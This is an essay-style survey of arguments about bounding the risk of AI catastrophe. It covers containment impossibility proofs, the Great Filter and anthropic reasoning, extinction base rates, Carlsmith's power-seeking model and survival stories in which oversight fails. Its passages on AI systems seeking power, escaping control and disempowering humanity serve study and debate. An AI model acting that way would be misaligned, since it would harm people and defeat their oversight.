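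Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent. Fox objects that the theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's inputs and outputs. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question might not count as intelligent, however good its answers were. Containment may also depend on how a machine works, since the machine could expose a secret in its memory without including the secret in any answer. Fox is right about the limits of Rice's theorem, but the proof about harm doesn't use it.

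### Checking particular programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

The same theorems apply to ordinary software. No procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever crash, yet researchers have proved that a particular operating system meets its specification. Linux, a different operating system, has a checker for small programs that people want to run inside its core. The checker is designed to accept only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Programmers can rewrite a rejected safe program in a form the checker can handle.

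Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such checkers can and can't do. Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a safe. Running a program that breaks this rule will eventually reveal the violation, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every program that obeys it. If the Goldbach program opened a safe instead of stopping when it found a counterexample, it would pass every test anyone has time to run, and only a proof of the conjecture could show that it was safe. For a harder rule, such as that a program must eventually answer every request, no procedure can confirm every case of obedience, and none can confirm every violation.

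But a checker only has to accept the programs people need and reject all the harmful ones, not classify every program. Pérez-Acle tried this on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, using methods that gave a verdict only when it could be proved. The methods settled the safety of 98.2 percent of the programs and were never wrong. An AI system is far more complicated, but the same approach could work if its designers made it easy to check.

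Alfonseca and colleagues reply that problems like epidemics and climate change require a machine that can run any program, so restricted programs would be no use for them. CSER answers that people could build a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That answer is less reassuring now that developers sell AI agents that write and run their own code. Still, a machine that can run any program doesn't have to run every program it could write. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, but people choose which calculations to do. Developers could likewise let an agent run only the programs that a checker accepts.

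Practical problems make it doubtful that anyone will soon prove an advanced AI safe. A proof needs an exact statement of what the machine must not do, and nobody knows how to state "never harm people" as exactly as "never open the safe". Today's language models also contain billions of numbers set by training, and nobody designed those numbers to be easy to check. These problems are serious, but the halting problem doesn't imply that they are permanent.

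### Finite machines and changing machines

Another reply to the impossibility proofs is that they assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it receives no new input and hasn't opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever and never open the safe. Whether the safe will ever be opened is therefore decidable for any real machine.

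The reply that computers are finite is weaker than it looks. A memory of only 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. A computer taking a billion billion steps a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to go through them. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program must take roughly this long on some of them. Designing programs to be checkable is a better reply.

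*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that an AGI's alignment can't be permanently guaranteed, even if its hardware is finite and people check it repeatedly. The argument partly relies on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no procedure can confirm every rule that holds across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could, in principle, verify one fixed system. But an AI might rewrite itself, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that having a second AI check the first doesn't help, because anything able to audit a general intelligence would have to be one too, and would need its own auditor.

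The result about self-modification is again about all systems and all changes. Developers could instead allow a machine to make only those changes that come with a proof of safety. The machine might need great intelligence to find the proof, but a short, simple program could check it, so the auditor need not be another general intelligence. This restriction would rule out some safe improvements and might make progress much slower. Competitors might be unwilling to wait for a proof, but that would not make one impossible.

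### Is advanced AI uncontrollable?

Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends the broader claim that people can't remain safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems. But people might fail in the hardest case and still succeed in others, and Yampolskiy accepts that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. His argument therefore also depends on a prediction about what people will build, namely that advancing technology will eventually force them to face the hardest case.

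Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. The lack of a proof is a good reason not to assume that a solution exists, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who warns that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of limits on what people can do with AI or know about it. They sort them into five kinds:

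- Limits on deduction, which include the halting problem.
- Limits on induction, because many theories fit any finite set of observations.
- Indistinguishability, where different inner workings produce the same data.
- Trade-offs between goals that nobody can fully achieve together.
- Intractability, where a solution would take too much time or memory.

The results vary in strength. Brcic and Yampolskiy list Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem as proven, but say the proof that AI is uncontrollable is not fully rigorous and holds "under degenerate conditions". A degenerate case might be the order "Disobey this order", which no machine could consistently follow, but a machine that failed to follow it could still be safe. They conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100 percent guarantees of security.

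In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) tries to reach a stronger conclusion from definitions alone. A superintelligence is more intelligent than any human, and Rudnick claims that only something at least as intelligent could limit what it does. An AI that a human could limit would therefore not be a superintelligence, so Rudnick concludes that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible.

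Rudnick considers a counterexample, a fungus that takes over ants' muscles and makes them bite onto a leaf. The fungus is less intelligent than the ant but controls it. He answers that his premise applies only to superintelligences, so an example about ants can't refute it. But the narrower premise, that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit one, is almost exactly what he set out to prove. Supporting it would require evidence about what greater intelligence lets a machine do, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't provide any.

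### From unprovable safety to likely harm

The theorems do rule out a tool that correctly sorts every possible program into safe and harmful, so no regulator can sensibly demand one. They also refute the argument that the risk from AI is zero because a perfect checker will examine every system.

Yampolskiy goes further, saying that anything less than 100 percent safety is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. Nothing people use meets that standard. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people open apps every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they may be right. But the theorem applies equally to both, so it gives no reason to think the superintelligence is more dangerous.

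The concession about errors doesn't give a lower bound on the risk either, because Alfonseca and colleagues say the error rate, though positive, could be arbitrarily small. The errors also need not be dangerous. A checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe makes many mistakes, but only by rejecting safe programs.

Pérez-Acle says that his theorems give no probability of harm. He tested 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and only 1.6 percent broke the rule about the safe. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every known violation. Random programs are a poor guide to AI, and a machine trying to deceive its checkers might write programs that are much harder to check. But whether a machine would try depends on its goals, which the theorems don't cover.

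A small risk can become a large one if people keep taking it. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. But if safety research halved the risk each year, the total would stay below 2 percent no matter how long people continued. Neither case comes with a perfect guarantee of safety, so the lack of one doesn't show which case to expect.

These theorems give a lower bound on the risk only when combined with a premise about which systems people will build and how often such systems cause catastrophes. Suppose there is at least a 90 percent chance that developers will release a superhuman system that nobody has proved safe. If such a system has at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is at least 9 percent. If we can show only that it has at least a 0.01 percent chance, the lower bound is 0.009 percent. The theorems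 don't determine which figure is right, because that depends on the system's goals and abilities and on other protections, such as human oversight.

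## Do our survival so far and the absence of visible aliens limit the risk?

Some people use two general observations to argue that the risk is limited: humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, and astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. They do so without examining any machine's goals or abilities.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to colonisation of the universe. The first is a suitable star system. Later steps include single cells, sex and tool-using animals, and the eighth is humanity's present position. Life on Earth has moved into every habitat it could reach, so Hanson expects some members of any advanced civilisation to colonise other stars and visibly alter them. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in the visible universe seems to have produced such a civilisation. At least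 one step must therefore be very improbable, and Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter.

If the improbable step is behind us, humanity has already been very lucky, but if it is ahead, almost every civilisation at our stage fails to go further. Hanson thinks evidence of alien life would probably be bad news, because the easier it is to reach our stage, the harder the remaining steps must be.

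The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is the filter. AI advances much faster than space travel, so he expects civilisations to build superintelligence while they still live on one planet, where a single disaster can end them. He estimates that a civilisation sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. To compare this with the silence, he uses the Drake equation for the number of such civilisations in the galaxy at any one time:

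N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

The first three factors are the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, and the number of suitable planets in each system. Their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three are the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and technology, and Garrett uses an optimistic product of 0.1. L is the number of years a civilisation sends signals. N is then 0.01 × L, which is one to two civilisations if L is 100 to 200 years, so it is no surprise that searches have found nothing.

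The silence fits Garrett's proposal, but it doesn't show that he is right, because it would fit just as well if civilisations were rare rather than short-lived. He notes that biologists suggest much lower values for the middle three factors. If their product is one in a million, N is only 0.1 even if civilisations last a million years. If Garrett is right, and our civilisation is typical of those that reach our stage, the lower bound on the probability of catastrophe is close to 1.

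### Would a destructive AI be visible?

Katja Grace argues in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* that an AI that destroyed its makers could colonise space itself, and that a superintelligent AI would presumably be better at it than humans. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI") concludes that if such AIs had commonly wiped out civilisations like ours, we should see them spreading, or they should already have wiped us out.

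If 1,000 other civilisations had reached our stage, near enough and long enough ago for us to see what followed, and each had a 1 percent chance of producing a visibly expanding AI, the chance that none did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. That chance would reach 5 percent only if each civilisation's chance of producing such an AI were below 0.3 percent. If we were sure that those civilisations existed and that ours is typical of them, we would therefore have a strict upper bound on the risk from this kind of AI.

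The bound doesn't cover disasters that leave nothing behind to expand. Garrett accepts that machine civilisations could spread through the galaxy, but in one of his scenarios AI weapons start a nuclear war that destroys both the machines and their makers. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) describes another disaster of this kind. If a million people in each civilisation could end it with an engineered organism, and each had a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year, half of all civilisations would be gone after about 700 years and only one in 10²⁴ would remain after 56,000 years. If AI helped people make such organisms, it could be part of the filter even if it never spread beyond its planet.

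An AI might also not try to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that rational machines would stay at home. It replies that what is rational depends on a machine's goals, and that a machine with the goal of preserving life or knowledge would have reason to send out quiet probes. This is a good reply to Popov, but quiet probes would be hard to see, so it also weakens the inference from the absence of visible aliens.

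A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objected that an AI expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion. At 99.9 percent of light speed, it would cross 100,000 light years and arrive only 100 years after that light. Hardly anyone would see it coming, and people can live only in places it hasn't reached, so they would nearly always see an empty sky even if such AIs existed. Another reader answered that if such AIs were common, they would have filled most of space early on, so most civilisations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier than ours. The empty sky is then still evidence against such AIs, but only for someone who thinks our late arrival needs explaining.

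### Our own odds

The 0.3 percent limit holds only if other civilisations have existed. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* assumes that humanity is unlikely to be unique, and concludes that there is no good reason to worry about AI whose demand for resources keeps growing. But life may be extremely rare. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites Anders Sandberg and colleagues, who suggest that estimates of how often life begins could reasonably differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

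A reader might think it equally likely that there have been 1,000 other civilisations within view and that there have been none. Independently, she might think it equally likely that a civilisation like ours has a 90 percent or a 1 percent chance of producing an expanding AI. The empty sky almost rules out the 1,000 civilisations, because even at 1 percent each, the chance of seeing nothing would be only one in 23,000. But if humanity has always been alone, the sky would be empty however dangerous AI is. She therefore ends up almost certain that humanity is alone, but still evenly divided between 90 percent and 1 percent.

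So the argument limits how often expanding AIs have appeared in the universe, but we can learn little from it about our own chance of producing one. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* also allows that a planet might have a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life might have only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

Earth's history is a poor guide to whether the early steps were hard. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The three hardest would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, those three take an average of only 12, 14 and 14 minutes. In the same way, life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily, because nobody would be here to study the fossils if any step had taken too long. This is called an observation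 selection effect. Observers exist only if certain things have happened, so finding that they happened may be weak evidence about how likely they were.

### Does our existence suggest that the filter lies ahead?

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on which principle of self-location we use, that is, which rule for reasoning about which possible observer one is. One such principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), treats a person's existence as evidence for worlds that contain more people she might be. Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. According to SIA, anyone created should think heads twice as likely as tails.

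*SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010) uses SIA to argue that the filter is probably ahead of us. In Grace's example, three planets can pass through three stages of life, and humanity is at the second stage. The filter stops two of the planets in each of three equally likely worlds.

| Position of the filter | Planets reaching stage 1 | Planets reaching stage 2 (ours) | Planets reaching stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
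| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

SIA weights each world by the number of planets at our stage. This gives odds of 1:1:3, so the chance that the filter is ahead rises from one third to three fifths. With a filter that stops all but one planet in a million, the odds would be 1:1:1,000,000. Anyone who accepts SIA and this model therefore gets a lower bound close to 1 on the probability that humanity never colonises the universe, though humanity might still survive.

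Grace's *SIA says AI is no big threat* argues that humanity is very unlikely to produce an AI that takes over the reachable universe. If we were about to produce one, nobody near enough to affect us would have done so before. The whole filter would then be behind us, and very few civilisations would have reached our stage. SIA favours worlds where many have. If the alternative is a million civilisations at our stage, none of which expands, SIA multiplies the odds of that alternative by a million. The upper bound on the risk from an expanding AI would be tiny, but the risk from disasters that leave a silent planet would rise. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, accordingly treats the Great Filter and unfriendly AI as anti-correlated risks.

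These bounds are only as reliable as SIA, which has strange consequences. Bostrom imagines physicists about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. SIA may also count against a late filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that SIA favours worlds where advanced civilisations simulate enormous numbers of people like us, which they could do only if they got past the filter.

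Grace's model also leaves out time. *SIA won't doom you* objects that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. The age matters, since in a young galaxy we might see no aliens only because none had yet had time to expand.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed an argument that humanity will probably end sooner than people expect. It relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a rival to SIA. Under SSA, people should reason as if they were random members of some reference class, such as all humans who will ever live.

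About 117 billion people have been born so far. One hypothesis, Short, is that the final total will be 200 billion, and another, Long, is that it will be 200 trillion. A random human has a one in 200 billion chance of any particular place in the order of births if Short is true, and one in 200 trillion if Long is true. Being roughly the 117 billionth person is therefore 1,000 times more likely if Short is true. A reader who first gave Short a probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, should now give it odds of 1,000 to 99.

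| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering birth order | 1% | 99% |
| After applying SSA | 91% | 9% |
| After applying SIA as well | 1% | 99% |

The most common reply is to accept SIA. Long contains 1,000 times as many people, so SIA makes it 1,000 times more likely, which exactly cancels the effect of birth order. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument. If so, people must accept either the doomsday argument or the claim that a philosopher can settle physics without an experiment.

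SSA's results also depend on who belongs in the reference class. An expanding AI might create vast numbers of artificial minds. Grace points out that if those minds count, our being early humans is strong evidence against such an AI. If only humans count, it is strong evidence for one, because the AI would keep the total number of humans small. SSA can therefore support either an upper or a lower bound on the same risk, and it doesn't determine which reference class is right.

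Even the 91 percent figure is not a probability of catastrophe from AI. Short allows another 83 billion births, which would take about 640 years at the current rate of roughly 130 million a year. Human births might also stop without a catastrophe, because people choose not to have children or their descendants become something we wouldn't call human.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave a version in 1993 that needs no specific hypotheses. He assumed that we are observing humanity at a random point in its lifespan. If humanity is 200,000 years old, the chance that it ends within a century is 100/200,100, or about 0.05 percent. But if we assume instead that we have a random place in the order of all human births, with 117 billion births so far and 13 billion expected in the next century, the chance is 13/130, or 10 percent. The principle of indifference gives no reason to count years rather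 than births, and the choice changes the answer 200-fold.

### Humanity's age and natural extinction

Humanity's long survival limits how high some risks could plausibly be. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used it to estimate the greatest plausible risk of extinction from natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They set t to 200,000, a cautious figure for the age of our species.

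If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving that long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the true risk is lower. It is also likely to be below 1 in 87,000, since at that level humans would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving. If we count the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the likely bound falls to 1 in 870,000. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.1 percent over a century.

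But any species that looks back at its history will find that it has survived so far. If science always took at least 200,000 years to develop, every species able to date its own fossils would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was. Its survival would then be no evidence of safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that science could have developed sooner. In one of their examples, science would normally take a million years to appear and extinction only a thousand. The few species that developed science before dying out would do so after about 1,000 years on average. A species that finds it has survived for 200,000 years is therefore probably not in such a dangerous world. When they modelled science as a single chance event, correcting for the selection effect changed their bounds by less than a factor of two.

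The bound depends on the assumption that we could have found ourselves with a much shorter history. Some evidence supports this. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The extinction rates of other mammals, which didn't have to survive for us to exist, are also consistent with the bounds.

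### Why the record doesn't cover AI

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. If he was right, and if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years before nuclear weapons existed is no evidence against that figure.

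The record for AI is very short. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and humanity would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving the four years since even if the annual risk had been 44 percent. By the standard that gives an annual limit of 1 in 87,000 for natural causes, survival therefore rules out only AI risks above 44 percent a year. It limits the risk from more capable future machines even less.

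The hundred or so major inventions that humanity has already survived give a longer record. If each had a 2.3 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be about 10 percent. A reader who regards AI as a typical invention could therefore take 2.3 percent as a rough upper bound on its risk. But people fear AI mainly because it could make plans of its own, which earlier inventions couldn't do. The selection effect also matters here, because someone who takes it for granted that she is alive in 2026 would find that no earlier invention had killed everyone, however dangerous they had been. She can get the bound only if she treats being alive this late as something that might not have happened.

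## Can multiplying the steps of an argument bound the probability of catastrophe?

We can infer little about AI from humanity's past survival, so people who want a probability often break the future into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. Carlsmith did this in six steps for one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which very capable AI systems that make plans and understand power try to gain more of it than anyone intended them to have. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to estimate the same steps, and Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Each figure below assumes that the claims above it are true.

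| Claim about the period to 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
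| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six claims multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith gives reasons the claims might be false. Developers might have little reason to build planning systems, for example, if collections of specialised tools can do the same work. Early accidents might alarm people enough that they prevent worse ones. And failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage could still fall far short of disempowering humanity, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

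The superforecasters' figures imply a 42 percent chance that the first three claims are all true, compared with 21 percent for Carlsmith's. But given those three, their figures for the remaining claims multiply to only 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. So they disagree mainly over whether people would contain the damage, rather than over whether anyone will build dangerous systems. The disagreement is also partly ethical, since the last claim depends on how bad a future without human control would be. Carlsmith says this makes him less inclined to defer to forecasters about that claim.

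A product of six numbers is very sensitive to small changes in them. If each of Carlsmith's figures were 20 percentage points lower, the total would be 0.4 percent, and if each were 20 points higher, capped at 100 percent, it would be 26 percent. His 2022 revision to more than 10 percent could therefore reflect modest changes to the individual figures, such as raising the 65s to 75, the 80 to 92 and the 40s to 46.

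Carlsmith regards the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound even on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with how humanity could avoid destruction over the next few thousand years, rather than with the steps that would lead to it. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They describe four ways to avoid it and raise a challenge to each.

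In a technical plateau, the science is too difficult for anyone ever to build an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this would require a barrier that lasts for millennia, while possible obstacles, such as larger language models failing to learn to plan or developers running out of human writing to train them on, may matter for decades. Progress would also have to stop early, since millions of AIs no more intelligent than people might be dangerous enough.

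In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Governments would have to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible causes of a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but car accidents kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned cars. An accident bad enough to guarantee a ban is less likely than a smaller one, and it might destroy humanity. None of the precedents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

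In *Automation and its Discontents*, the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over lost jobs could lead to a ban instead. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such unrest has usually only delayed automation, as when the Luddites opposed textile machines in England. They find one lasting success in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. But unrest in one country does little to change the law in another, and any country that kept developing AI could expect to grow faster than those that stopped.

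In the alignment story, powerful AIs exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us. This could be true even of AIs that don't care about us, such as ones interested only in obscure mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this will happen, partly because companies will build AIs to help them beat competitors, and partly because AIs and people may want the same resources and fight over control. Even harmless AIs might not solve the problem for long. If they all left for space, for example, developers would build others that stayed.

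In another commentary, *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc objects that rivals such as states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because each can do the others serious harm, and people may have no way to threaten a vastly more powerful AI. They add that even states might cause an extinction over thousands of years.

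In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy them. But every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. If the annual risk is constant, a 99 percent chance of surviving 3,000 years requires that risk to be below about 1 in 300,000. Better AI could improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind at times and think a few such periods could be enough to destroy us. They also expect developers with safe systems to use that safety to build more powerful ones.

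These are good reasons to doubt each story, but they don't establish how likely each is to fail.

### At least 5 percent?

Humanity survives if any of the four stories comes true, so the probability of destruction is the probability that all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, one after another. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails.

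The chance for each coin must therefore be the chance that its story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. To estimate her chance of survival, she should ask how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. It doesn't matter whether the second would also send one when she no longer needs it.

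They give five examples of what different people might believe:

| Chance of success if earlier stories fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
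| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only ninefold. (Cappelen and colleagues say the chance of survival differs by a factor of 6,561, but it differs only about threefold.) Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance, and they put the resulting risk between roughly 24 and 81 percent. The lower figure should be about 32 percent, because four failures at 75 percent each give 0.75⁴. The mistake remains in the published version and may have come from multiplying by 0.75 a fifth time, which gives 24 percent.

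Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They imagine someone who gives the two plateaus at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. This person must then accept at least a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, they must be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work, because 0.2 × 0.25 is 0.05. Cappelen and colleagues think optimists must therefore hold strong opinions.

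The arithmetic is right, but 75 percent is less demanding than it sounds. Someone who gives alignment an even chance, and oversight an even chance if alignment fails, is 75 percent confident that one of them will work. If all four stories are equally likely to succeed, the risk falls below 5 percent once each has about a 53 percent chance, and at 60 percent each it is 2.6 percent. To defend the claim that the risk is at least 5 percent, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that these mildly optimistic estimates are unreasonable, and their challenges aren't precise enough to do that.

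### Stories that the lists leave out

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. He imagines a world with many superhuman AIs, some hostile to human goals and beyond human control. If one tried to take over, the others might stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as an unusual case of oversight, but nobody is supervising anything, and their points about fallible supervisors and off switches don't apply.

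Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated risk too high, so Dung treats the product as an upper bound. He recommends pairing it with a lower bound from a calculation like Carlsmith's. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. The strong optimist's 0.01 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent conflict in this way, provided the catastrophe counts as destruction on both definitions.

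Dung argues against completing the list with a fifth story in which humanity survives in some other way, because nobody can estimate the probability of a story described only as not being one of the others. Stretching "oversight" to include a world of rival AIs has the same problem unless the person making the estimate has thought about that world.

In their responses, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that the product of their probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, and they are willing to add a world with many AIs as a fifth story. They describe a simple model in which such a world is safer than one with a single AI. Suppose 30 percent of AIs care about people. If there is only one AI, humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about 30 percent of the resources. But the AIs might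 fight instead, or the hostile ones might be more capable.

But they doubt that their list leaves out much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend could always stay away for another reason, but the estimate will usually be about right. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the party estimate relies on experience of why people miss parties, and we have no experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

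If Cappelen and colleagues' method gives only an upper bound, it can't by itself support their claim that the risk is at least 5 percent. The moderate optimist's risk of 6.25 percent would fall to 4.4 percent if a neglected fifth story had a 30 percent chance of saving humanity after the other four failed. To establish a minimum, they would have to put an upper limit on the chance of every survival story, including any that nobody has thought of.

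Even with a complete list, Dung's bounds could be wrong if the numbers are wrong. If alignment has only a 10 percent chance of success instead of the moderate optimist's 50, the product is 11.25 percent, so 6.25 percent is not an upper bound. Similarly, overestimating the probability of any of Carlsmith's six steps could put his product above the true risk.

The two calculations also concern different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues don't count humanity as destroyed if AIs hold political power and people keep their personal freedom. Carlsmith's disempowerment might include that case, so part of his 5 percent may fall outside the event their upper bound covers. The difference in dates isn't a problem for combining the calculations, because a lower bound on the risk by 2070 is also a lower bound on the risk over thousands of years.

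Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises the opposite problem, that a survival story could come true and still not save anyone. A technical plateau might prevent superintelligence, but many weak AI systems could still spread through banks, armies and government and gradually make them fragile, until some shock made them all collapse. The 2008 financial crisis developed this way, though no single bank was powerful enough to cause it.

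Cappelen and colleagues reply that this wouldn't count as a technical plateau on their definition, because the AIs were powerful enough to destroy humanity over a long period. This keeps the formula correct but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, so a reader who gave it a 50 percent chance while thinking only of superintelligence should now give it less. Cappelen and colleagues also mention a disaster that their method leaves out, in which the race to build powerful AI leads America and China into nuclear war before either has built it.

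### When safeguards fail together

If a reader estimates each story's probability of failure assuming that the earlier stories have failed, she can multiply her estimates. But it is hard to imagine a world in which three stories have already failed, so people may instead estimate each one on its own. The product is then correct only if the failures are independent.

Suppose each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of failing, and we don't know how the failures are related. The chance that all four fail could be anything from 0 to 50 percent. It is 50 percent if they always fail together, perhaps because the same reckless competition would defeat them all. It is 0 if two of them never fail together, for example if governments would ban the research whenever the science turned out to be easy. The 6.25 percent figure is only one possibility within this range. Hanania's calculation with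 eight reasons for safety has the same weakness.

Dependence can also come from ignorance. Imagine that all four safeguards have the same failure rate, x, and fail independently once x is fixed, but that we have no idea what x is and regard every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that all four fail is x⁴. That is 0.01 percent if x is 0.1, 6.25 percent if x is 0.5, and 65.6 percent if x is 0.9. Averaging over all values of x gives

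∫₀¹ x⁴ dx = 1/5

or 20 percent. Each safeguard still has a 50 percent chance of failing, considered alone, yet the risk is more than three times the moderate optimist's. The high values of x add much more to the average than the low ones take away.

We can get the same answer one step at a time. The first safeguard fails with probability 1/2. Its failure is evidence that x is high, so the probability that the next one fails rises to 2/3, then to 3/4 and finally to 4/5. Multiplying these four gives 1/5. A person who kept using 1/2 would be ignoring what each failure reveals about the others. *What Are the Odds?*, another commentary on the survival stories, likewise argues that someone who is indifferent about the safeguards should put the risk higher than it first appears. (An even spread over x is itself an application of the principle of indifference, so 20 percent is an illustration of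 the effect and not an estimate of the risk.)

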